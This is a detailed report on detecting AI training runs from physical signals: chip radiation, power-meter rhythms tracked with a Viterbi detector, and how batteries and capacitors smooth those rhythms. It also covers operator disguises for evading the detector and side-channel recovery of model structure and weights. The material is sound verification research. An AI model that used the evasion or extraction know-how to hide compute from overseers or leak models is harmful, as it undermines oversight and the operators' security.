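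Horvath and colleagues' results show that a GPU's radiation can give a misleading reading of its clock speed. They tuned their receiver to 2,565 megahertz, the GPU's standard speed under load, and found a signal there. When they gave the GPU larger batches, its software reported 2,865 megahertz, but the radiation at that frequency was negligible and the signal at 2,565 remained. The researchers suspect that the clock was jumping between speeds. A verifier who relied on the stronger signal would have thought the chip was running about 10% slower than its software reported. The memory clock also radiates much more strongly than the processor's, so a verifier would have to know which clock a signal came from. However, the team was looking for leaked weights, and equipment designed to track the clock might do better.

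Clock speed alone would be weak evidence of training. GPUs adjust their speed to load, temperature and power limits, and heavy inference can push a chip to the same limits as training does.

### Sound

Microphones have less evidence behind them than any of the other sensors. Maia and colleagues note that researchers have extracted cryptographic keys from audio recordings, so sound can carry information about a computation. In a server hall, though, fans would probably drown out the faint noise of electrical parts. Fan speed usually follows temperature, so fan noise would respond as slowly as heat does.

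### What else the sensor would reveal

All the attacks on model designs used signals that a verifier might want to collect, and both purposes need similar signal quality. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well at about 38,000 samples a second. Maia and colleagues reconstructed networks at 47,000 and warn that a lower rate would miss short operations, so a strict limit on the sampling rate would give some protection. But the two rates are close enough that a probe able to recognise training might also reveal a model's structure.

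Weights are much harder to recover for now. Horvath and colleagues placed their antenna a metre away and targeted single weights of the language model, assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. After two million recordings, the correct values ranked among the top 12 of 5,106 candidates. The team does not consider this attack practical yet. At close range, however, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on a different chip.

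Scher and Thiergart think physical signals should depend little on what users ask. Maia and colleagues' work supports this, since the signal they measured depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the values being processed. Horvath and colleagues found a measurable difference between fixed and random inputs, but only after 50,000 recordings, far more repetition than ordinary use would provide. Mixture-of-experts models may expose more of users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed it from the experts a model had selected. A verifier's sensor would have to recover those selections, which is harder than detecting training.

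Operators may best protect their secrets by controlling what information leaves the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the devices only on site and under the operator's supervision, and that operators inspect a random sample of the devices themselves. An automated check could analyse the raw signal and report only whether the site had complied. That would reveal almost nothing about a model, but it would also give inspectors little help in working out why an alarm went off. Baker and colleagues would therefore let the check release more detail after an ambiguous result, although this would put the operator's secrets at greater risk.

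## Finding training in a simulated facility's power meter

A meter on a data centre's main supply is much less intrusive than a probe on every chip, but it is too slow to show the brief optimiser updates that Gargiulo and Kulp relied on. The verifier can look only for the rhythm of training, which is mixed with the power draw of everything else on the site. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large site, so they simulated one and tested whether a detector could find that rhythm in both open and disguised training.

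### The simulated site

The training model is the two-phase cycle from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Each simulated run has its own basic frequency *f*₀, between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (cycles per second). Iteration *i* lasts

T*ᵢ* = 1 / (*f*₀(1 + ξ*ᵢ*)),

where ξ*ᵢ* is a random deviation, typically about 10%. The deviations are independent, so over many iterations the average frequency stays close to *f*₀. To imitate the longer slowdowns that faults cause in real runs, Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift, which lets the frequency wander away from *f*₀ and gradually pulls it back.

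The model's 30% drop in power during communication depends on many chips waiting for each other, and a lone chip has no communication phase. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, drawing about 370 watts and varying by only a few watts, or about 0.4%, with each iteration. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in published measurements. Less than 4% of the variance in power lay between 0.2 and 1 hertz in recordings of fine-tuning on single servers, compared with 30% in a rack where several servers trained together.

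The rack recording is only 152 seconds long and gives relative power, so it is better evidence that the rhythm exists than of how large the swing is. Chaudhary and colleagues write that no public measurement shows how large the swing is across a whole facility, or what share of the chips have power draw that rises and falls in step.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, because they expected it to be intermittent, small and housed on separate low-power equipment. Large inference services no longer fit that description. Because a verifier needs a model of permitted work to set a threshold, Kimpson and colleagues built a model of inference, adding the irregular fluctuations of decode and prefill to a constant load of half the peak power. The decode fluctuations are typically 40% of peak power, but they have no steady rhythm, so the strongest frequency stands out from its surroundings only about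 a tenth as much as in training.

Ko and Zhu also chose the split between the main workload (90% of the peak AI load) and the small permitted jobs (10%). They settled on it after discussions with data-centre developers and describe it as an educated estimate.

### Following a rhythm that moves

The detector adapts a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also search for faint tones whose pitch slowly changes. It starts with five minutes of meter readings and subtracts their average, so the overall power level doesn't affect the decision. It then cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. This produces a spectrogram, a map of fluctuations by time and frequency. The detector uses the 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, which are 0.0625 hertz apart.

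Next, the detector compares each frequency with the others in the same frame. If S*ₖⱼ* is the strength of frequency *k* in frame *j*, and M*ⱼ* is the median strength in that frame, the contrast is

L*ₖⱼ* = ln(S*ₖⱼ* / M*ⱼ*).

An ordinary frequency has a contrast near 0, and a frequency ten times stronger than the median has a contrast of 2.3. If all frequencies get stronger by the same factor, the contrast doesn't change.

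The detector then looks for the best path through the map. A path selects one frequency *kⱼ* in each of the N frames, and its score is the average contrast along the way, minus a penalty for changing frequency:

V = (1/N) max [ Σ L*ₖⱼ*(*j*) − λ Σ |*kⱼ* − *kⱼ*₋₁| ].

Here L*ₖⱼ*(*j*) is the contrast of the selected frequency in frame *j*, and the penalty λ is 1 for each step of 0.0625 hertz. Moving one step raises the score immediately only if the new frequency is at least *e* (about 2.7) times as strong as the old one. A drifting training rhythm can still score well because it moves gradually and stays strong. Inference also produces strong spots on the map, but they are scattered, so a path connecting them would lose points with every jump.

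There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead works through the frames in order. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each frequency, because a worse path to the same point can never overtake it. At the last frame, it picks the best of the 23 remaining paths.

Finally, the detector flags the window as training if V exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated permitted windows exceeded it. It was about 0.91, while an example window of inference scored 0.73. They used only 200 permitted windows for each test, so the 1% is two windows, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

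When the operator did not hide training, this line tracker detected every training window if the frequency's typical drift was 0.4 hertz or less. It detected 99% at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz, which is extreme drift for a rhythm near 1 hertz.

Tests that look for a fixed frequency did much worse. One searched the whole window for a single high peak. It caught 98% of windows without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 hertz and 23% with 0.4 hertz, because the drift spread the peak over many frequencies. Another required the cycle to stay in phase for the full five minutes and never caught more than 3%, because even ordinary variation between iterations puts the cycle out of phase.

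### How good the meter has to be

Many power meters report an average over a short interval instead of an instantaneous value. Averaging over τ seconds reduces the amplitude of a cycle at frequency *f* to

|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

of its original size. For a 0.9-hertz cycle, averaging over 0.5 seconds keeps 70% of the amplitude. Averaging over 1 second keeps only 11%, because the interval covers nearly a whole cycle and the highs and lows almost cancel.

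The meter must also take more than two readings per cycle to record the cycle at its true frequency. With fewer, the cycle appears at a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. At one reading a second, a 0.9-hertz cycle appears at 0.1 hertz, outside the range the tracker searches.

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Undisguised training windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
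| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. Half of the simulated training frequencies are above 1 hertz, too fast for this meter to record correctly, but a 1.3-hertz rhythm appears at 0.7 hertz, which happens to be within the range the tracker searches. A meter that filters out such fast cycles before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency searched.

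Aliasing can also make signals unrelated to training appear in the searched range. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that came from the backup-power units of a data centre in Virginia and lasted about two hours. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would have recorded it at 0.7 to 0.8 hertz, in the middle of that range. Averaging each reading over half a second would have left about 4% of the oscillation's amplitude.

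Grid engineers have already encountered this problem. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency mine in Texas whose power appeared to swing by 25 megawatts at 7.5 hertz. A faster recorder at the same place showed a 50-megawatt swing at about 23 hertz. A verifier would therefore do better with a filtered meter that samples faster than the minimum.

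Chatterjee and colleagues report that electricity companies widely use phasor measurement units, which typically send 30, 60 or 120 readings a second and have long been used to track oscillations between 0.1 and 2 hertz. These units are fast enough, but the companies' ordinary control-room systems are too slow because they update only every one to five seconds.

The rhythm also has to reach the meter, but electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can suppress some frequencies more than others. In the simulation, removing half of the swing around any one frequency made almost no difference to detection, but removing 90 to 100% around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz cut it to between 45 and 63%. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) explains why moderate smoothing is not enough to hide training. If the smoothing is linear, the load still repeats at the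 same frequency. Energy storage that flattened the load completely would leave the tracker nothing to follow, but the simulation does not include it.

### Eight disguises

Kimpson and colleagues next simulated an operator trying to hide training. They tried eight disguises at various strengths, 46 settings in all, but did not combine the disguises. They also measured how much four of them slowed training on a single A100. They report the slowdown as extra time per token, so 100% means that training takes twice as long.

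| Category | Disguise | Lowest share of windows detected | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Irregular pauses between iterations | 76% | 159% at that setting |
| Timing | Exaggerated drift in the rhythm | 97% | 356% in one of the stronger settings |
| Timing | Varying the work in each iteration | 27% | About zero |
| Timing | Random slips in when iterations start | 100% | Not measured |
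| Frequency | Moving the rhythm within the searched range | 100% | Not measured |
| Waveform | Softening the changes in power | 100% | Not measured |
| Waveform | Using more power during communication | 100% | Upper limits only |
| Mixing | Reducing training's share of the load | 100% | Not measured |

Seven of the eight could hide a large share of windows from the fixed-frequency tests. Against the tracker, only extreme variation in the work per iteration hid more than a quarter. Irregular pauses made training take 159% longer, a throughput loss of 61% by Gargiulo and Kulp's measure, yet still left three quarters of the windows detectable. Longer pauses, which made training take 375% longer, hid even fewer windows.

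Two of the perfect detection rates may be partly due to the simulation's design. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the load, they gave the freed share to the small training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. The tracker may have detected those rhythms instead of the main run's. An operator would be more likely to mix training with inference. In a separate test, though, other classifiers caught every run that made up half the load alongside unrelated work.

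At full strength, the disguise that raises power during communication should nearly flatten the main run's cycle, yet the tracker still flagged every window. It was probably detecting the small permitted jobs, which stand out more when the main load is steady. If so, a site with very steady inference and a few permitted training jobs could also set off the detector.

### Why uneven batches slow learning

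An operator who uses gradient accumulation can change how many small batches go into each update. This varies the length of each iteration, which breaks up the rhythm in the power draw. The disguise doesn't reduce throughput, because the chips never have to wait, but the model learns less from the same amount of data.

The reason is that larger batches bring diminishing returns. Each example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and a batch averages these estimates. Once the average is accurate, more examples add little. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the progress from one update with a batch of size B, relative to an update with a perfectly accurate gradient:

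*h*(B) = B / (B + B_noise).

B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the estimates differ between examples. It approximates the critical batch size, above which larger batches start to waste data. Dividing the progress from one step by B gives the progress per unit of data, 1 / (B + B_noise). With a noise scale of 14 small batches, roughly what Kimpson and colleagues measured, each small batch in a group of 8 contributes 1/22. In a group of 80, it contributes 1/94, less than a quarter as much. Extreme variation in group size puts much of the data into the largest groups, where each example contributes least.

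Kimpson and colleagues measured this cost by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text. They tested two versions of the disguise, one that increased the average batch size and one that left it unchanged.

| | Larger average batch | Unchanged average batch |
|---|---|---|
| Windows hidden from the tracker | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computation to reach the same model quality | 267% | 93% |
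| Tokens ordinary training needed for that quality | About 109 million | About 207 million |

The version with an unchanged average batch size slowed training less and was harder to detect, so an informed operator would have little reason to choose the other. Its slowdown fell to 81% after the researchers tuned the training settings separately for disguised and ordinary training, which is still four times the 20% that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could accept. For the version with larger batches, the formula predicted a slowdown of 163%, well below the measured 267%.

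These estimates may not apply to a frontier model. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, by training copies of a partly trained model further with different batch sizes and finding the largest that did not make the model worse. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the original theory does not fit training with a newer type of learning-rate schedule.

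The loss of training efficiency at scale therefore depends on how close the operator's normal batches are to the critical size. An operator with much smaller batches could vary them with little loss. In Scher and Thiergart's example of Llama 3.1 405B, each iteration processes about 16 million tokens, close to the level Merrill and colleagues measured, which suggests little room to vary the batch size without losing efficiency. However, the critical size tends to grow with the amount of training data, so a very long run might have more room. An operator could also create room by starting from smaller batches, but the chips would then exchange gradients more often for the same amount of data.

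### From five-minute windows to whole runs

A disguise that hides 73% of a day's 288 windows still leaves about 78 exposed. But the verifier can't rely on a single flag, because a compliant site would also produce about three a day. If false alarms were independent, a verifier that accused the operator after one flag would wrongly accuse a compliant operator on about 19 days out of 20.

Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive windows. Their test compares each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated permitted windows. The share that score at least as high is the window's p-value, *p*, which the test converts into

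*e* = 1 / (2√*p*).

A score that only 1% of permitted windows reach gives *e* = 5, a score that a quarter of them reach gives 1, and a very low score gives about 0.5. The test multiplies these values as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. For permitted work, *e* averages 1, so each new window leaves the product unchanged on average. The chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is therefore at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with that limit.

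| Observation time | Runs caught, larger average batch | Runs caught, unchanged average batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would not catch all the remaining runs. For 25 of the 200 runs with an unchanged average batch, the evidence did not grow over time, so this test would probably miss them even after months. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its basic frequency, which the simulation drew at random. An operator who wants to hide training and knows the detector could test planned runs against it and pick one that escapes. The 87% is an average over random runs, so the rate against such an operator could be much lower.

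The verifier could also improve the detector by using a score that adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of only the best one. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this, detection in single windows rose from 45% to 61% for the version with larger batches and from 28% to 36% for the other. They did not repeat the day-long test with this score.

The limit on false alarms also assumes that permitted windows are independent. At a real site, one permitted job might run for weeks and raise the score of every window. The product could then keep growing even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

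### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects any steady or slowly drifting rhythm, whatever causes it. To test how serious this problem is, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model and ran them through three classifiers that use more features than the tracker. Each classifier flagged each load as training at least 97% of the time.

One of the five performs every step of training and then discards the updated weights. No power meter could distinguish it from real training, but an operator with something to hide would gain nothing by running it. The more worrying cases are ordinary activities: a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Most of the simulated versions are modified copies of the training model, so the high rates are not surprising. The rates show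 that a rhythm is weak evidence of training, but they don't measure how often a compliant site would produce one.

Hardware can produce rhythms of its own. On the A100, the chip's power management caused a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips act independently and their fluctuations partly cancel, whereas the swings of synchronised training add up. A verifier could also list each site's known rhythms and ignore those frequencies, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could move the training rhythm to one of them.

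Measurements from a real site show that this method is promising but can give ambiguous results. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines about a year of grid measurements around a 100-megawatt data centre supplied by the Virginia utility Dominion Energy. After a transmission line went out of service, operators noticed power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts and suspected that the grid was unstable. The longer record showed that the swings came from the data centre's own load, which rose and fell once every 2.5 seconds and had done so before the outage.

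At other times the site's rhythm was 0.7 or, most often, 0.2 hertz, and it sometimes drifted. A rhythm like the one in the simulation can therefore pass through a real building's electrical equipment and reach a meter outside. The real site's swings were 10 to 15% of its rated power, smaller than the simulated swings, which were about 21% of the simulated site's peak. Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the chips were running. The rhythm may have come from training, but a verifier with only these measurements could not have ruled out another cause.

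### Slow and unsynchronised training

The most common rhythm at the Virginia site, 0.2 hertz, is below the range the tracker searches, and the rhythms of many training runs may be too. Chatterjee and colleagues put the usual range for training iterations at 0.1 to 1 hertz, and *EasyRider* includes a measured rack trace that repeats every 22 seconds, or 0.045 hertz. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, which they based partly on the multi-server rack recording, about 40% of runs would have a rhythm below 0.3 hertz.

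Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who deliberately slowed the rhythm would have to use larger batches, and that learning would suffer. That argument doesn't help with a model so large that its iterations are slow anyway, such as the 6.2-second iterations in the Llama example. The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies, but a 16-second frame is too short to hold a 22-second cycle, and longer frames would make it harder to follow a drifting rhythm. A cycle with abrupt changes also produces fluctuations at multiples of its frequency, so a 0.2-hertz cycle can appear at 0.4 and 0.6 hertz. The tracker might therefore still catch some slow runs, but the simulation did not test this.

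The study also leaves out training without a shared iteration. If groups of chips train at their own pace and rarely exchange updates, as in low-communication methods that can spread a run over several sites, their power swings may not add up to a single rhythm. The study labeled one of its simulated control loads asynchronous, and the three classifiers caught it 47 to 100% of the time. But that load was a single run with a very unsteady rhythm, so the result is weak evidence about many groups working independently.

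### How realistic the simulated signals are

The reported detection and false-alarm rates depend on how well the simulation matches a real site. Ko and Zhu took the settings for their model of training from published studies, found that its output resembled public power recordings, and had researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta review it. However, they could only make a qualitative comparison, and the main frequencies differed from those in the rack measurements they looked at. Limited support from measurements is common in the field. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres and other large computing loads and found that almost all simulations of power oscillations use synthetic power profiles or profiles derived from chip telemetry.

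The inference model matters even more for false alarms, and Kimpson and colleagues have not compared it with any measurements. If real inference has more regular rhythms than simulated inference, compliant sites will cross the threshold more than 1% of the time. Recordings published by Wang and colleagues could provide a first check, since some of their inference measurements were taken every 20 milliseconds. But the recordings cover single servers, so they cannot show how the fluctuations of thousands of chips combine. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

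A verifier could also set the threshold with recordings of the monitored site's real work instead of simulated inference, but would have to be sure that no hidden training was running during the recordings. As in Kimpson's signature check, training in the reference recordings could raise the threshold enough to hide later training.

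## Power smoothing and energy storage

A meter can detect the regular power swings of training only if they reach it. Operators have a growing reason to smooth out these swings, which can disturb the electricity grid when they are large. The equipment that does this would also help an operator hide a training run, so its presence doesn't show why the operator installed it.

### How training can disturb a grid

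Power stations cannot follow a load that changes every second. *EasyRider* reports that a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes training sites whose demand changes by tens to hundreds of megawatts in one second. The mismatch pushes the grid's voltage and frequency away from their normal values.

A regular swing in power is more dangerous if it matches a frequency at which part of the grid naturally oscillates, because each cycle then adds to the last. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, recorded a large training job on racks of H100s and found its power fluctuations concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Distant regions of a grid can swing against each other below 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators can do so between about 1 and 2.5 hertz. From about 7 hertz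 upwards, the shaft that joins a turbine to its generator can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. Training with abrupt changes in power can reach this range too, because those changes produce weaker fluctuations at multiples of the basic frequency.

The best-documented grid oscillations had causes other than AI training. In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida set off swings across the eastern grid. Choukse and colleagues write that these caused no serious disruption, but *EasyRider* describes damage to generators hundreds of miles away. The faster oscillations in Virginia and Texas came from backup-power units and a cryptocurrency mine. The evidence that training causes oscillations is less detailed, though Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting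 AI Workloads* (2026) warns of sustained swings of tens of megawatts at 0.05 to 1 hertz.

### What grid operators allow

If a cluster draws 100 megawatts for half of each one-second cycle and 70 megawatts for the other half, the strongest frequency in its power draw has an amplitude of 2/π times the 30-megawatt swing, or about 19 megawatts above and below the average.

*Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, limits regular oscillations in a site's power draw to 0.25% of its nominal power in either direction, up to a maximum of 2.5 megawatts. The limit applies to sites above 10 megawatts that get their final approval after June 2026. The example cluster would have to reduce its oscillations from 19 megawatts to 0.25, a 76-fold cut, unless IESO accepted its particular load pattern after a study.

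Texas may be more lenient than Ontario. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) describes a proposal by ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to limit the difference between the highest and lowest power in any five seconds to 10 megawatts. The example cluster could comply by cutting its swing from 30 megawatts to 10. A grid-side meter would then still record a strong rhythm in Texas but very little in Ontario.

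Some rules also limit ramps, the longer rises and falls in power draw when a job starts or stops. Ontario allows 20 megawatts a minute. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 10 megawatts a minute for Alberta, whose grid is small and has few connections to its neighbours. According to the guide, sites must also keep oscillations within what the grid can tolerate, but the grid operator has not yet published the figures.

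### Keeping the chips busy

Data centers can flatten the load by giving chips extra work whenever they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs matrix multiplications when a GPU's activity falls and stops them when training resumes. It could raise power to the chip's full rating and slowed training by less than 5%. However, the software had to check the GPUs every millisecond, which occupied many of the servers' CPUs, and a fault in the extra work could crash the training job.

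The larger cost is electricity. Filling the troughs completely would raise the example cluster's average power by 18%, from 85 to 100 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 15 megawatts would cost about $13 million a year.

Newer chips can do something similar in hardware. NVIDIA's GB200 lets the operator limit how fast a chip's power rises and falls, and set a minimum power level while a job is running. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recorded training job and found that the job would use 10.5% more energy. In the example, such a minimum would shrink the swing from 30 megawatts to 10 and raise average power by about 12%.

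The floor cannot go above 90% of rated power, and the chip can briefly exceed its rated power by 10%. Choukse and colleagues therefore calculate that the chip's draw can still vary by at least 20% of rated power. This method alone cannot flatten the load, and the remaining swing repeats at the same rate as the training.

### Storing energy instead

Storage avoids most of this waste by charging when the chips draw less power and discharging when they draw more. For a swing of size ΔP and a cycle of length T with equal halves, the store has to supply half the swing for half the cycle. The energy it moves is

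E = (ΔP/2) × (T/2) = ΔP × T/4.

For the example cluster, this is 30 megawatts × 1 second / 4 = 7.5 megajoules, or about 2 kilowatt-hours. An electric car's battery holds far more energy but could not deliver the 15 megawatts the store must supply.

Power rating therefore matters more than capacity. The batteries in the *EasyRider* prototype can discharge at up to 2.4 times their capacity per hour. At that rate, a 15-megawatt battery needs a capacity of about 6.3 megawatt-hours, roughly 3,000 times the energy it moves in a cycle.

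The battery may need to be larger still to limit wear. Each day, the example's store goes through 86,400 cycles and delivers 180 megawatt-hours. Using a model of battery ageing, *EasyRider* predicts a life of about 60 years on one measured H100 trace, but only a decade on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings, where the average current would drain the battery in about four hours. The example's store charges or discharges at 15 megawatts all the time, so it would need a capacity of about 58 megawatt-hours to keep its average current that low relative to its size. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a battery sized for power alone could wear out quickly.

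Capacitors withstand frequent cycling better than batteries but hold little energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies that store 65 joules per GPU, with capacitors taking up about half of each supply's volume. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with these supplies, the rack's peak demand on the grid fell by 30% and rapid fluctuations in demand shrank substantially.

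The longest cycle these capacitors can flatten depends on the size of the power swing. Li and Li list 132 kilowatts for a 72-GPU rack of the previous generation, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. A 30% swing would be 550 watts, and 65 joules could flatten cycles of that size lasting up to about half a second. *EasyRider* puts the limit at about 60 milliseconds, which is close to how long 65 joules could cover a drop of more than a kilowatt. By either estimate, the capacitors would only partly flatten a one-second training cycle.

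Storage capacity matters only for slow ramps. If the example cluster stopped suddenly, Ontario's limit would require its demand to fall from 100 megawatts to zero over five minutes. Storage would have to absorb about 4.2 megawatt-hours, 2,000 times as much as in one training cycle. Since jobs seldom stop this way, Choukse and colleagues recommend using storage for the regular swings and letting the chips burn power during the occasional ramp. NVIDIA's system works similarly.

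### How much a rack battery removes

Stanford researchers tested the *EasyRider* design on a 10-kilowatt prototype that sits between a rack and the rest of the building. An electrical filter removes power fluctuations faster than about 4 hertz, and a battery handles slower ones. The prototype kept power changes below 10% of the rack's rated power per second. In a test on a small server with two old GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler computation, partly because the filler software needed a warm-up period.

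The battery follows a simple rule that reduces a fluctuation at frequency *f* to

1/√(1 + (*f*/*f*_b)²)

of its original size, where *f*_b is about 0.016 hertz in the prototype. The table applies this to the 100-megawatt example, with the same 30-megawatt swing at different cycle lengths.

| Length of one cycle | Energy needed to flatten it completely | Share of the rhythm that remains | Remaining amplitude |
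|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 kWh | 0.8% | 0.15 MW |
| 1 second | 2 kWh | 1.6% | 0.3 MW |
| 6.2 seconds | 13 kWh | 10% | 1.9 MW |
| 22 seconds | 46 kWh | 33% | 6.3 MW |

At one cycle a second, the result is slightly above Ontario's limit. The slower cycles exceed the limit many times over, so complying would require a battery that responds more strongly to slow changes. This kind of equipment is therefore less effective at hiding long iterations, which are common in the largest runs, from a grid-side meter.

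The prototype cost $3,500. At the same price per watt, equipping 100 megawatts of racks would cost $35 million, which is less than three years of electricity for filler computation would cost. An operator who has to comply with grid rules for many years therefore has a financial reason to choose storage.

Batteries can also go at the site's grid connection, where they can help with slower changes in the whole site's demand, but they leave the building's wiring and transformers exposed to the swings. Pooling storage there also saves little, because the chips in a synchronous run all need it at the same moment. Both *EasyRider* and Choukse and colleagues favour storage at the rack for these reasons, although neither measured how well a site battery performs.

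### Which meters still record the rhythm

Smoothing changes what a meter records only if the meter is on the grid side of the equipment.

| Where the smoothing happens | Where a meter still records the full swing |
|---|---|
| Battery at the site's grid connection | Anywhere between the battery and the chips |
| Battery at the input of each rack | Between the battery and the rack |
| Capacitors in the rack's power supplies | Inside the rack, after the power supplies |
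| Power floor or filler work on the chip | Nowhere |

Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker for a meter that receives the chips' power signal unaltered by storage or anything else, though the tracker tolerates moderate filtering. Even the 0.3 megawatts of variation left by a rack battery might be detectable over a long recording. That depends on how much the power draw of cooling pumps, fans and other equipment not smoothed by the battery varies at similar frequencies, which would have to be measured at a real site.

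A verifier could also put a meter on the energy store. If the load on the grid is perfectly flat, the store's charging and discharging must exactly offset the swings in the chips' power, so its current contains the complete training rhythm. The verifier can also calculate the chips' power by adding the store's output to the power drawn from the grid, after allowing for losses and other equipment. The two meters need synchronised clocks, but at one cycle a second, a 10-millisecond error would distort the result by only about 6%.

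Storage inside the racks makes metering more expensive because the verifier would need access to the wiring inside them, and a 100-megawatt site could contain about 760 racks of 132 kilowatts. Checking a random sample would reduce the work. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of the racks, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one rack used by the run. The operator must not know which racks have working meters, or it could keep training away from them, so the verifier might have to fit identical housings to every rack. Comparing racks would also help, because the power draw of racks in the same synchronous run should rise and fall together.

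Filler work and power floors are a harder problem because they change the current that the chip itself draws. A probe on the chip's cable could still pick up the fast fluctuations that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise an optimiser update. It is not known whether filler work would mask these fluctuations, but a bench experiment could test this.

### Disclosing the equipment

A verifier cannot treat smoothing equipment as a sign of bad faith when grid rules require it and chip makers build it into their racks. It also cannot take a flat reading on the grid side as evidence of inference without first knowing what lies between its meter and the chips.

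Grid operators already collect much of this information. Ontario requires applicants to say whether a site will run AI training or inference, and to describe its backup power systems, load fluctuations and any regular oscillations. In the United States, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, urges grid companies to collect similar details, including the percentage of each use at mixed sites. It also recommends a new study when a site's use changes significantly. These recommendations are not binding. The information also comes from the site's owner, so a verifier can check it but can't treat it as proof of what the chips are doing.

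The same rules are bringing better instruments to these sites. Ontario requires continuous high-resolution monitoring of oscillations, and NERC recommends disturbance recorders. In *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026), Zhang and Rose say that ERCOT may need more than 30 readings a second to see the oscillations that threaten generators, far more than the tracker needs. But these instruments measure power at the grid connection, after any smoothing, so they are in the wrong place to detect training on a well-smoothed site.

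A verification agreement could require the operator to declare where each energy store is, how much power it can deliver and how it responds to changes in load. Inspectors could then run a known test load and compare power readings from both sides of the store. If the grid-side reading were flatter than the declared equipment could make it, the site would probably have undeclared storage or smoothing. Storage between the inner meter and the chips would be difficult to hide from inspectors, because flattening a one-second cycle would take about twice the capacitance that fills half the space in NVIDIA's power supplies.

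How a site uses its energy storage could provide further evidence. A battery that delivered 180 megawatt-hours a day in one-second cycles would be hard to explain at a site that claimed only to serve users. The GB200 has a built-in counter that tracks use of its power-smoothing feature, because the feature wears out. But the verifier would need a way to read the counter without relying on the operator's software.

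An agreement could also favour storage over filler work and power floors. Storage protects the grid without changing the chips' own power draw, so a meter between the storage and the chips can still measure that draw. An operator who used storage to meet grid rules would waste less electricity and would have little reason to flatten power at the chip, except during an occasional ramp.

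## What total energy can and cannot establish

Batteries and capacitors can shift the times at which a site draws electricity, but apart from some losses they don't change the total it uses. A verifier who cannot see how the chips' power draw varies over time could therefore still measure the total. Every operation uses energy, so the total should set an upper limit on how much computation the chips did.

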